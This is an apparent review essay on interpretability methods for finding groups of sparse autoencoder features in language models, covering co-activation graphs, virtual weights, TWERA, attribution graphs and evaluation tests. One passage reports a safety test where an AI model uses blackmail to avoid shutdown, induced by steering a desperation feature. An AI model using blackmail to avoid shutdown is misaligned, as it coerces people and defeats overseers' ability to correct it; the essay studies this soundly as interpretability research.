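Groups that follow topics can still help someone find the features relevant to a subject. In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) mapped the features that a Gemma model uses on a biology textbook. They shortlisted features that were more active on this book than on textbooks about world history and geology, or that concentrated in particular chapters. They then removed features that didn't represent a recognisable and distinctively biological concept, such as those for punctuation, formatting and general textbook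 prose.

They linked the remaining features by how often they occurred together, at four window sizes. For each graph, they measured how much of the total link strength joined features associated mainly with the same chapter:

| Window | Link strength within the same chapter |
|---|---|
| Sentence | 87% |
| Paragraph | 81% |
| Subchapter | 58% |
| Chapter | 23% |

Much of the structure therefore disappears with long windows, probably because most biology features fire at least once in many chapters. The high figures for short windows are less impressive than they look, because the filter had already favoured features concentrated in particular parts of the book. The topic explanation also predicts agreement with chapters.

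Winnicki and colleagues add descriptions to the links, based on sentences in which both features fire. These descriptions can correct a misleading label. One feature was labelled "yellow", but the sentences it shared with a feature for national parks were mostly about Yellowstone. The researchers call the result a knowledge graph, because its links have meanings as well as strengths.

They also used a transcoder to make a second graph, from layer 20 to layer 21. A link in this graph requires both features and a transcoder feature to be active. The first feature must also point in a direction that helps activate the transcoder feature, and the transcoder feature's output must point towards the second feature. The researchers describe a link as an account of how one concept appears to lead to another, not as a literal claim about unique causes in the model. They didn't test whether the links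 predicted the effects of removing features.

In *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026) instead made a separate graph for each feature. The points are the 30 tokens that appear most often near the feature's strong activations, and the links join tokens that appear near each other. Two features count as similar if their graphs have similar patterns of connection, called motifs, even if the tokens differ. In principle, this could group features that play the same role in different programming languages.

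The results don't give much reason to use the graph method. The researchers divided 2,048 features from GPT-2 Small into ten clusters and checked whether each cluster had mostly one type of token, such as letters or symbols. The graph method scored 0.760, compared with 0.754 for clustering by decoder direction and 0.854 for comparing the features' most common tokens. All ten decoder clusters consisted mainly of symbol features, so giving every feature the same label would also score 0.754. The graph method found one cluster dominated by letters, which decoder directions missed, but the token comparison separated letters better. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues present the method as a complement to simpler ones and limit their claims to surface patterns in the text.

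### Removing and strengthening groups

To show that a group of features does something, researchers have to change it and see what happens. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in Gemma 2 2B in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. They grouped features that fire together within a single prompt, instead of across thousands of documents.

For each prompt, they took the five most active features on every token in each layer. They linked a feature to one in the next layer if the correlation between their activations across tokens was above 0.9. They then dropped features that fire on more than 1% of tokens in ordinary text. Each remaining set of connected features, which they call a component, was a candidate module.

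For a prompt about the capital of China, the researchers found one component for China and another for capital cities. The model originally gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. After they switched off the China component, its top five answers were the capitals of other countries (Madrid, Warsaw, Rome, Paris and Berlin).

The researchers also replaced one component with another. When they switched off the China component and strengthened the one for Nigeria, the model's top answer to a question about China's language was English. They could change the concept (such as the country), the relation (such as capital or currency), or both. The table gives the average share of attempts in which the model produced the intended new answer.

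| Task | Change the concept | Change the relation | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Facts about countries, single features only | 83% | 83% | 75% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

These tests used prompts in a different format from the ones used to find the components, so the components weren't tied to one format. Most were also fairly specific to their task. Removing the components for country facts left accuracy at 100% on verb transformations and 93% on translations. The verb components were much less specific, and removing them cut accuracy on country facts to 73%.

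This is good evidence that some groups of co-active features affect the model in predictable ways, but weaker evidence that joint firing alone is enough to identify modules. Deng and colleagues selected the components by hand, partly based on the effects of removing them. For the translation and verb tasks, they combined several components to represent each concept or relation. They think a simple algorithm could replace the manual selection, but it would still rely on testing the effects.

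The features in a component may also be less distinct from one another than they seem. Two features that fire only on the token "China" in a prompt have a correlation of exactly 1 across that prompt, even if they behave differently in other texts. Dictionaries for neighbouring layers often contain near-duplicates, so a China component could largely be one concept repeated across layers. If so, changing the whole component might work better than changing a single feature mainly because it leaves fewer copies unchanged. Comparing the components with groups of the same size chosen another way would help to settle this.

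### Firing together or acting together

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, made a direct comparison between joint firing and joint influence. They studied neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, not SAE features. For each of ten million prompts, they estimated how much each neuron affected the model's top prediction y by calculating

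|h · ∂ log p(y) / ∂h|

where h is the neuron's activation. A neuron scores highly only if it is active and a small change in its activity would change the prediction. The researchers kept the top five neurons in each layer and linked those that appeared together unusually often, given how common each one was. An algorithm then divided the graph into communities of up to 128 neurons.

The communities were tested on new prompts by measuring how far interventions moved the model's predicted probabilities. A community counted as explaining a prompt if removing it changed the prediction a lot, and keeping it while removing nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers changed the prediction little. The layers also had to matter for that prompt, since otherwise almost any group would meet the second condition.

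One community makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". It consists of six neurons in six layers that contain 86,016 neurons in total. On most prompts ending in "an", the prediction survived when the researchers kept only these six neurons and four others. Those four rank among the most important neurons on more than a fifth of all prompts. Removing any one of the six had almost no effect, because the others could make up for it, but removing several did have an effect. Testing neurons one at a time would therefore have missed the group's importance.

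Communities explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of the new prompts. Shilov and colleagues then repeated the experiment with one million prompts and different ways of choosing the neurons. The communities explained 9.9% of prompts when they chose neurons by both activity and influence, but only 2.5% to 2.7% in three versions that used activity alone. Communities made by shuffling neurons between groups explained 2.9%. Grouping neurons by joint firing was therefore no better than chance at finding groups that passed the causal tests.

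This result supports the main objection to co-activation graphs, although it may not apply fully to SAE features. The most active neurons on a prompt could be highly active on almost every prompt, whereas SAE features fire rarely, and Deng and colleagues removed the common ones. The experiment also considered only the last token of each prompt. A similar comparison of SAE features, applying the same tests to groups based on firing and groups based on influence, would be more informative than another measure of how well lobes match directions.

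The communities also had little in common with lobes for code or scientific papers. A language model classified 42% of the communities as completing common phrases and 20% as suppressing particular words. Only 9% concerned a topic, and these covered 3% of the prompts that the classified communities explained. At the setting used for this classification, 5,281 communities each explained at least ten prompts, but all the communities together explained less than 6% of prompts.

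## Can the connections between features show how they are organised?

Co-activation is a poor guide to which features act together, so the next place to look for groups is the connections between features. If related features connect more strongly than unrelated ones, as Olah conjectured, the network's wiring diagram, or connectome, should show how its features are organised. Unlike co-activation, the connectome wouldn't depend on a choice of texts. Olah's main evidence came from image-recognition networks whose layers have separate branches.

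### Neurons that gather in branches

A branch is a part of a network whose neurons can't use the outputs of neighbouring branches until the branches rejoin. InceptionV1 has nine blocks, each with four parallel branches. Its design doesn't assign subjects to the branches, so one might expect every kind of neuron to appear in all four.

*Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) found that similar neurons are often in the same branch. In one layer, all 30 curve-related neurons are in a branch that contains 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. If each curve neuron had been placed in a branch at random, the chance of all 30 being in that one would be less than one in 10²⁰. In the layer before it, all nine neurons that distinguish colour from black and white are in a branch with 32 of the 256 neurons.

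That calculation assumes that each neuron ends up in a branch independently of the others. Curve neurons probably use many of the same inputs, so one chance event early in training could have put all 30 in the same branch. A division that recurs is more convincing evidence. AlexNet, an earlier image-recognition network, has two branches in its first layers because its designers trained it on two processors. One branch learned black-and-white edge detectors and the other colour detectors. The same division appears when researchers retrain AlexNet, split the first layers of other networks, or train on photographs of places instead of objects.

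Voss and colleagues suggest that specialisation reinforces itself. The second half of a branch can build only on the features the first half provides, and those features are useful only if the second half uses them. A small early surplus of curve neurons could therefore lead to more of them. The specialised branches in InceptionV1 are also smaller than their neighbours and cover larger patches of the image, which may contribute. But patch size can't be the whole explanation, because the two branches above cover patches of the same size in adjacent layers with similar features, yet one specialises in colour and the other in curves.

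A small experiment at the end of the article matters more for Olah's argument because it works without branches. The researchers took the weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which are unbranched, and ignored their signs. They used singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main patterns in a table of numbers, to give each neuron a position based on which neurons it connects to. Colour and black-and-white neurons were far apart on the first axis. The second axis seemed to run from coarse to fine detail.

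This suggested that a layer with four branches would divide by level of detail as well as colour, and a small network the researchers trained to test this seemed to do so. Olah preferred the map to the branches because it places each neuron on several axes instead of assigning it to one of two groups. However, the experiment covers only the first two layers of a vision network, and the researchers judged by eye what the axes meant and put question marks after both labels.

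### Why superposition could hide the order

In later layers the specialisation breaks down, and Olah thought superposition was the likely reason. Features that rarely occur together can share neurons, so one neuron might carry part of a dog feature and part of a car feature. Its connections would mix both, and a map of neurons would place it between the dogs and the cars. If researchers separated the features first, the specialisation should reappear.

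*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) tried this on five later layers. The SAEs covered whole layers, without information about which neurons belonged to which branch. In one layer, the smallest branch accounted for about 40% to 60% of each animal-part feature, while colour features relied heavily on a different branch. This matches Olah's prediction, but the paper presents selected examples and doesn't compare them with the share expected from an even spread.

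### How to calculate a connection between two features

In language models, researchers can calculate the connections between features from the features' vectors. Each layer adds its output to a running total of activations called the residual stream, and later layers read from that total. A transcoder feature reads from the stream along its encoder vector e and writes along its decoder direction d. The virtual weight from a source feature s to a feature t in a later layer is therefore

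V(s → t) = d_s · e_t

If the weight is 0.3 and the source fires at strength 4, the target receives 1.2 from it. For a cross-layer transcoder, Ameisen and colleagues replace d_s with the sum of the source's decoder vectors for every layer before the one where the target reads the stream.

This is only the direct connection within one token. A feature can also affect another through attention or through a chain of other features.

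### Large weights that do nothing

Every feature has a virtual weight to every later feature, and most of these weights arise by chance from superposition. Suppose a layer has 4,096 dimensions and all the vectors have length 1. The dot product of two unrelated vectors then typically has a magnitude of about 0.016. If a target feature has a million possible sources, about 1,400 of them will have a virtual weight with a magnitude above 0.05 by chance alone. A genuine connection with a weight of 0.05 could not be distinguished from these by its weight.

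Researchers call these accidental connections interference weights. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that makes a model name a game, many led to features with no clear relation to games. Two features can have a large virtual weight between them but never fire together on real text, and then the weight doesn't affect what the model writes.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained two small networks, differing only in their random seeds, to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions. The useful connections were clearly positive in both networks, but the accidental ones in one network were unrelated to those in the other. In a harder version, where the features had to interact, useful and accidental connections overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them. The researchers suggest that interference may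 be the main obstacle to understanding a whole model's circuits.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) then found clear cases of interference in a trained one-layer language model. The model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". But the largest direct weight from the last token, "IN", promotes the token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. The model still gets the word right because its other paths outweigh this one.

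Some large virtual weights are informative. The same model has a feature for Chinese text whose largest weights favour Chinese punctuation and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. But a researcher can't tell from a weight's size alone whether it is informative or misleading.

### Addition as a best case

Studying only the features that matter for a narrow task can avoid most of the interference. Ameisen and colleagues did this for sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. There are only 10,000 such problems, so they could plot exactly which problems each feature fires on. In their 18-layer model, 2,931 features were prominent on these problems, and most of the virtual weights between them made sense.

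The features fall into types that connect in sequence. Some features detect one of the numbers being added, such as a number ending in 6. These feed "lookup table" features, which respond to combinations such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. The lookup features feed features for properties of the sum. For example, a feature that makes the model output a number ending in 5 receives input from the features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8.

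The middle stage is necessary because a feature adds up its inputs and fires only if the total is high enough. Suppose a feature received one input for each number and fired for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The sums 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four inputs, so the two pairs have the same combined total. The feature would therefore also fire for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so it couldn't mean "the sum is 5".

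This is probably the closest thing in a language model to what Olah conjectured, because a few types of feature and the rules between them describe thousands of connections. But the researchers chose the task and labelled the types by hand, using a complete record of when each feature fires. They had made numerous mistakes when they labelled the features from ordinary text alone. Outside arithmetic, they mostly found the connections between features "rather difficult to understand".

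### Weighting connections by use

To cover more than one task, Ameisen and colleagues combined virtual weights with co-activation. Their measure is called target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA). If a_s and a_t are the strengths of the source and target, and E is an average over many tokens, then

TWERA(s → t) = V(s → t) × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

The fraction is the source's average strength, counting each token in proportion to how strongly the target fires there. If the two never fire together, it is zero and the connection disappears. Here are three invented sources for the same target:

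| Source | Virtual weight | Average strength, weighted by the target | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, never fires with the target | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| B, seldom fires with the target | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| C, always fires with the target | 0.01 | 5 | 0.05 |

TWERA correctly removes A, which looked like the most important source. When the researchers used TWERA to re-rank the connections of the feature for naming games, many more of the top connections made sense.

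C is more worrying because its virtual weight is a twentieth of B's, yet it now scores five times higher because it is active so often. Ameisen and colleagues found many real connections with extremely small virtual weights and high TWERA values. TWERA also handles inhibition badly. If one feature reliably stops another from firing, the two are never active together, so their TWERA is zero, even though the connection may be one of the most important in the model. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for known people and topics that suppress its "can't answer" features, and TWERA could easily miss that link.

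Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) object in *Circuit Insights* that TWERA values depend on the dataset, since they often differ so much from the raw weights. A connection that matters in legal documents could vanish from an average over computer code. This is especially serious for anyone looking for groups of features, because the connections were supposed to provide evidence independent of co-activation. Clusters based on TWERA could partly reproduce the topics that co-activation already finds.

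Their alternative, WeightLens, keeps only connections that are unusually strong compared with a feature's others. It uses them to predict which tokens should activate the feature, then runs the model on those tokens to check. For features that respond to particular tokens, the resulting descriptions are at least as good as those from existing methods. WeightLens can't produce stable descriptions of features that depend on context, which are the features for which knowing the connections would be most informative.

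### Do connections reveal what a feature does?

In May 2026 Anthropic reported a small test of whether TWERA adds anything to the usual descriptions of a feature. It began with two features that both fire on the word "green" when a model answers "What is the color of grass?" They are most active in similar texts and directly promote only tokens related to green. But suppressing the second feature changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the first has no effect on it.

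Their connections differ much more than their descriptions. The first feature leads to features for hex codes, the strings such as 00FF00 that specify colours in web pages. The second leads to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". The researchers therefore predicted that the first feature would matter for a question about the hex value of green. When they suppressed this feature, the model gave the code for blue instead.

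To see whether this holds more generally, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the group's features from most to least likely to be that one. The score is 0 if the right feature comes first and 1 if it comes last, so guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average rank error |
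|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its main downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Downstream features helped more than promoted tokens did, but the task remained hard. In a group of five, an error of 0.355 puts the right feature at position 2.4 on average, compared with 3 for guessing. Ten groups is also a very small sample. The researchers showed the candidates in several orders, which reduces the effect of list position but doesn't make up for the small sample.

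The same method helped in a safety test where an AI assistant can use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Several features seemed to be about desperation, but only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Strengthening that feature made Claude Haiku 4.5 use blackmail, but strengthening the others didn't.

Although these results concern single features, they give a reason to try grouping features by their connections. Grouping them by when they fire would probably put the two "green" features together, while grouping them by connections could separate them.

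### Groups made for one prompt

An attribution graph avoids most interference by describing how a model responds to a single prompt. Its nodes are the features active on each token, the prompt's tokens, the possible outputs, and error terms for whatever the transcoder missed. The strength of a link is

A(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

where w includes the virtual weight and any routes through attention. Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns, so each feature's input is exactly the sum of its incoming links. Features that aren't active don't appear, and neither do their accidental connections.

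Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. An algorithm removes the nodes with little influence on the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20% of the explanation. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links often remain, so the researchers group nodes by hand into "supernodes".

For example, a model asked to complete an acronym for the invented "National Digital Analytics Group" answered "DAG". Three features respond to "digital" in different contexts and with different capitalisation. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, so the researchers grouped the three into one supernode. This "Digital" supernode connects to a supernode for saying "D", and the "Analytics" and "Group" supernodes connect to ones for saying "A" and "G". When the researchers reversed the activity of the "Digital" or "Analytics" supernode, activity in the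 supernode for saying "DA" fell, as expected from the graph.

Supernodes are a second level of structure that makes the graphs readable, but each one is made for a single prompt. In a question about computers, the same three features might belong with other technology features, and their first letter would be irrelevant. A supernode can also include a feature that mostly responds to something else. The Michael Jordan supernode, for example, contains a feature that fires more strongly on the word "synergy".

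The researchers tried to automate the grouping by clustering nodes according to their decoder vectors and their links, but no method produced all the groups their explanations needed. They didn't measure how coherent the supernodes were, leaving readers to judge. Someone who chooses groups by hand to explain a known answer may well find a tidy explanation, so the tests that suppress or reverse a supernode are much stronger evidence than the diagrams.

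Combining supernodes from many prompts into one map would be difficult too. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all of them. Many narrower features contribute to the output "during", and a different subset of them is active each time. A general supernode would have to group features that rarely appear in the same graph.

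Attribution graphs also leave out why attention goes where it does. When a model repeats the name "Aunt Sally", for example, the graph traces the second "Sally" back to the first, but doesn't show that an induction head attended to the first "Sally" by matching the second "Aunt" with the first.

### A map from the weights alone

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, took the opposite approach in August 2026, using no prompts to draw the map and no dictionary of features. The map covers a model's own attention heads and neurons, together with the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back. For a component that writes to the residual stream through a matrix W, and a later one that reads from it through a matrix R, Wang calculates a coupling coefficient:

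C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

The bars mean the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The coefficient is high when the reader is most sensitive to the directions in which the writer is strongest. For two neurons, it is the absolute cosine similarity between the writer's output direction and the reader's input direction. If the directions were random, C² would average exactly 1/d in a stream with d dimensions, so every connection has a known chance level.

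GPT-2 Small has about 630 million possible connections of this kind, and Wang's program scores them all in 15 seconds. The model has 140,927 pairs of neurons with a coefficient of at least 0.2, compared with about 14 expected by chance. In each of the seven models mapped, between 70% and 89% of connections between heads were significantly stronger or weaker than chance. Untrained models showed almost no such departures from chance.

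Wang kept 1,051 unusually strong connections between GPT-2's 144 attention heads and used an algorithm to divide the heads into communities. There were five, each spanning at least eight of the model's twelve layers. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the known induction heads, which let the model continue a repeated phrase.

To test this community, Wang gave the model a random sequence of tokens twice and measured how much better it predicted the second copy than the first. Replacing the outputs of all 30 heads with their averages removed 94.7% of this improvement. Doing the same to random sets of heads, with the same number in each layer, typically removed 1.9%. The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8%, so the community also included other heads that support them or back them up. Similar tests on five other models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, gave the same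 result.

This is good evidence that weights alone can reveal a group that works together, and much stronger than a match between clusters and topics. But Wang tested only the community whose function was already known, so it is unclear whether the other four do anything coherent. The map also shows which components could communicate, but not which ones do so on a given text.

Heads can also be grouped into communities by their activity. In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) calculated both weight-based and activity-based connections between the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, then used the activity-based connections to form communities. The heads in this model come in groups of four that share some of their weights. On average, 79.5% of the heads in each group fell in the same community, compared with 68.5% by chance, so the method partly recovered this known grouping.

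Neither map uses learned features as its nodes. A head does many unrelated jobs, and so do most neurons. (A map of neurons may overlap somewhat with a map of features, since Shabalin and Piotrowski found that some transcoder features match a single neuron even in their role in a circuit.) Wang points out that a transcoder's features also read and write through fixed vectors, so they could be added to the map, but leaves this to future work.

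### Has anyone clustered the whole wiring diagram?

Nobody appears to have grouped the features of a large language model by their connections. Ameisen and colleagues studied the connections of selected features and the features for addition. Winnicki and colleagues built their transcoder graphs from the links active in a chosen passage. Turner and colleagues calculated all the virtual weights of their one-layer model, but they tried to remove weights rather than group features.

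Size is one obstacle, because the 30 million features in the largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku form about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ pairs. But a computer can analyse raw virtual weights using the encoder and decoder vectors, without storing every product, which makes the size easier to handle.

Raw virtual weights may add little to what researchers can already learn from feature directions. If two features in the same layer have the same decoder vector, they have identical virtual weights to every later feature, and similar decoder vectors give similar weights. Clustering features by their raw outgoing connections would therefore largely repeat a clustering by direction, with more emphasis on the directions that later features read. The new information is in which of the possible connections the model uses, and identifying those requires dealing with interference.

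The diagram would also depend on the dictionary. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a chain of seven Copenhagen features when they used a separate transcoder for each layer. With a cross-layer transcoder, the chain collapsed into features in the first layer. The shorter version is easier to read, but it omits how features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen one another in later layers, so it would be inaccurate if the original model also works that way.

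Removing interference may not be enough either. The one-layer model has 2.9 million parameters, which expand into about 331 million virtual weights between its tokens, positions, features and outputs. Turner and colleagues ranked these weights by how much they affect the model's predictions. Removing the least important 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.3, but still left almost 100 million connections. They estimate that 90% of the total benefit comes from about 2.4% of the weights, which is still some eight million connections, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model.

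They suspect that the remaining connections are numerous because individual tokens and features are the wrong units for describing them. If the units were languages or parts of speech, thousands of weights might reduce to a simple rule, such as that tokens that end words lead to tokens that begin new ones. Researchers might then have to find the groups before they could understand the connections, which is the reverse of what Olah proposed.

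## How can we tell whether grouping features helps anyone understand a network?

A computer can cluster any large set of vectors, including random ones, so finding groups of features is no evidence that a network is organised. A proposed organisation should pass five tests: it should beat a null model, recur when researchers retrain the dictionary, shorten the description of the network, predict behaviour on new inputs, and predict the effects of interventions. A false structure could pass any one of these tests, and even a true structure that passed all five might not help a person understand the network.

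### How a false structure could pass each test

A null model has to suit the dictionary as well as the method. Grandien and colleagues scored the children of each parent feature by how similar their typical images were. In the H-SAE trained on CLIP, features picked at random had an average similarity of 0.85, compared with about 0.6 in an ordinary SAE. A score of 0.85 in the H-SAE would therefore be no better than chance, though it would be well above chance in the ordinary SAE.

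False structures can also beat a null model if researchers try enough groupings. If each of 20 similarity measures has a 5% chance of beating the null model by luck, independently of the others, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

To test whether groups recur, researchers should compare their members and not just their sizes. They could take pairs of features that appear in two dictionaries and are grouped together in the first, then count how many are also together in the second. By chance, about 0.1% would be together if the second dictionary had 1,000 equal groups, and half would be if it had two. Grandien and colleagues found that the size of each hierarchy barely changed between training runs, which is weaker evidence because hierarchies of the same size can have different members. Sizes can also match by design. Every H-SAE in their study had the same number of parents and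 children because the researchers fixed those numbers in advance, yet the H-SAE hierarchies made the least sense.

A grouping can shorten the description of a network merely by merging features that the dictionary had split. Replacing the hundred features for "the" with one entry removes 99 entries, but a smaller dictionary might have had only one feature for "the" to begin with.

Accurate predictions on new inputs can mislead as well. Olah gives the example of a vision model in which one layer detects snouts, fur and eyes, and the next detects dog heads. A simple classifier trained on the earlier layer would detect dog heads accurately, because those parts usually appear together. Someone looking for a "dog head" group in that layer would find one that worked on new photographs, although the network hadn't yet combined the parts into a dog head. Olah argues more generally that people who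 start with a plausible hypothesis about a network can easily find illusory evidence for it, because so much of the computation is correlated with it.

Interventions are the hardest test to pass by accident, but a group of features can still pass just because it is large. Removing fifty features will usually change a model's behaviour more than removing one, whether or not the fifty are related. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) controls for this by comparing swaps of a proposed group with swaps of matched random features. The same control would work for any grouping method.

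### Predicting what features do together

The most informative intervention test would check whether a grouping predicts which features interact. Suppose researchers keep a set S of features, remove the others, and measure some behaviour F. They can write the result as

F(S) = c + Σ aᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼ + …

where the first sum runs over the features in S, the second runs over pairs of them, and further terms cover larger combinations. If keeping feature A alone raises the score by 10, keeping B alone raises it by 10, and keeping both raises it by 35, then b for that pair is 15.

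Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how much variation in behaviour the single-feature terms leave unexplained. These terms left less unexplained for SAE features than for rotated versions of the same directions in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, which is good evidence that SAE features act more independently than arbitrary directions. But adding the pair terms improved the ranking of new feature combinations in all 18 cases. In one steering test, it raised the ranking score from 0.59 to 0.78.

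A million features form too many pairs for anyone to measure b for each one. With a good grouping, researchers would know which pairs were worth measuring, because the large values would fall inside groups and the small ones between them. Checking for this pattern would test Simon's near-decomposability on behaviour.

### Do groups give better control?

Deng and colleagues got better results by changing whole components than by changing single features, but they had chosen the components partly by their effects. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) tested an automatic way to group features. Existing methods score every feature by how differently it behaves in examples of wanted and unwanted output, then steer with the highest-scoring features. Liu and colleagues replaced some of these with features whose decoder directions were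 similar to a top scorer's, in case feature splitting had spread one concept over several features.

They tried this with four scoring methods, two models and three tasks: making text less toxic, changing its sentiment, and handling conflicts between a prompt and what the model had learned. The success rate rose in all 24 comparisons, but by only 1.4 percentage points on average, with gains from 0.02 to 4.5 points. The researchers also used a lenient threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.1). In a further test on toxicity, adding random features instead of the neighbours did worse than the existing methods. So similarity helped, at least a little, and the gain didn't come just from using more varied features.

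Only some of the neighbours seemed related in meaning. A feature for anger had neighbours for profanity and negative emotions, with cosine similarities of about 0.2. A feature for differing values in relationships had a neighbour for programming errors, with a similarity of 0.44. These are only a few examples, and the labels may be wrong, but they suggest that the closest directions don't always form the most meaningful group. In Anthropic's steering test, the two "green" features also had different effects despite looking similar.

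A feature's neighbourhood provides some useful information about how to control it. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) used the crowding around a feature's decoder direction to predict how strongly they would have to change the feature to get a fixed effect. The rank correlation was at most 0.55 in absolute value. On a second model, Qwen3-8B, crowding helped predict whether a feature could steer the model at all, but not how much steering the responsive features needed.

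### What have user studies tested?

The hierarchy method that Grandien and colleagues used comes from *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026), which also tested its graph on people. The researchers trained a Matryoshka SAE with 8,192 features on image patches from CLIP and linked features that tended to be active on the same patches. Participants saw pairs of features, with three images for each feature and the active regions highlighted, and rated how related the two features were from 1 to 5. The test included 990 linked pairs and 110 random ones. Participants rated most of the linked pairs as mostly or fully related.

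The researchers excluded anyone who rated a random pair above 3, reasoning that they had probably misunderstood the task or answered at random. This also excludes people who tend to see connections everywhere, and it guarantees low scores for the random pairs, so we can't tell from the remaining ratings how much better the linked pairs did. The filter would also miss some careless participants. Each batch of 20 questions had two random pairs on average, and someone answering at random would rate both of them 3 or less 36% of the time.

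A language model then judged whether the graph had correctly identified the parent in each of 1,000 linked pairs. It rated both features coherent in 727 pairs and identified a clear parent and child in 376 of those. Its choice of parent matched the graph's in 300 of the 376, or 80%, which is well above guessing. However, those 300 pairs are only 30% of the original 1,000.

More importantly, people can agree that two features look related without learning anything about how the network behaves. Other studies have had people use a working tool. In *ConceptViz* (2025), twelve computer-science students tried a system for exploring SAE features, including a map that arranges them in clusters. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), participants spent half an hour using a table of features to investigate a model that classifies news articles. The task was deliberately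 open-ended. Sessions like this are good for improving a tool, but they don't measure whether people end up with correct beliefs about the model.

A better experiment would give everyone the same features but randomly assign each person to see them as a searchable list, sorted into the proposed groups, or shuffled into groups of the same sizes. Participants would then predict the model's answers to new prompts or look for a fault the researchers had planted. The shuffled groups are needed because any neat menu might make people feel they understand the model.

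### Summarising a whole turn

Anthropic has tried to reduce how much people have to read without grouping the features. An ordinary SAE produces feature activations for every token, so a 500-token reply with 100 active features per token has 50,000 activations to interpret. In June 2026, Anthropic described turn-averaged SAEs, which researchers in its Fellows Program had developed. The researchers averaged a model's activations over all the tokens in each conversation turn and trained an SAE on the averages, so the same reply would have about 100 active features in total.

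In one example, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the assistant wrongly answers 95. The most active features of an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic. The most active turn-averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles, which is what someone checking the model would want to know.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the two kinds of SAE and preferred the turn-averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to use the features to pick the right turn from ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% of the time with ordinary ones. This task is easier with ordinary features because they often identify particular words from the turn.

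Averaging could hide the very features a safety researcher is looking for. If a feature for deception fires at strength 10 on one token out of 500, its average strength is 0.02, and it may not appear among the active features. The method also leaves the dictionary the same size. It makes each conversation quicker to read, but reading a hundred conversations this way still doesn't give a person an overview of the network.

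### Could AI systems read the features for us?

If the list is too long for people to read, perhaps a language model can read it for them. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues tried this on all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). GPT-4 looked at texts that activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation. It then used only that explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each token of a text, and the researchers scored the explanation by how well the predictions matched the neuron's real activity. Most explanations scored poorly, but more than a thousand scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

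Olah called this work an interesting proof of concept and thought the approach had a significant chance of becoming very important. The approach still depended on solving superposition, because a good explanation of a polysemantic neuron would have to list several unrelated things. SAEs later provided better units to label.

Language models can now group features as well as label individual ones. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) compared automatically made supernodes with human-made ones for 15 attribution graphs. The automatic ones were as interpretable as the human ones, or slightly more so, by two automated measures. But groups based on AI-written labels will repeat any mistakes in those labels, as *Circuit-Diff* (2026) points out.

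*ADAG* (2026) avoids this problem by grouping features before labelling them. For each pair of features, it calculates one similarity for the inputs that drive them and another for the outputs they promote. It replaces negative similarities with zero and takes the harmonic mean of the two. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.45. If two features respond to the same inputs but push the output in opposite directions, the result is zero, so the measure gives no reason to group them.

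Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) skip the dictionary altogether. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models as a pair. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector h and writes a description z of a few paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the vector. Training makes the average of

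‖h − R(z)‖²

small, where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. A description can therefore earn a high reward only if it contains information about the activation.

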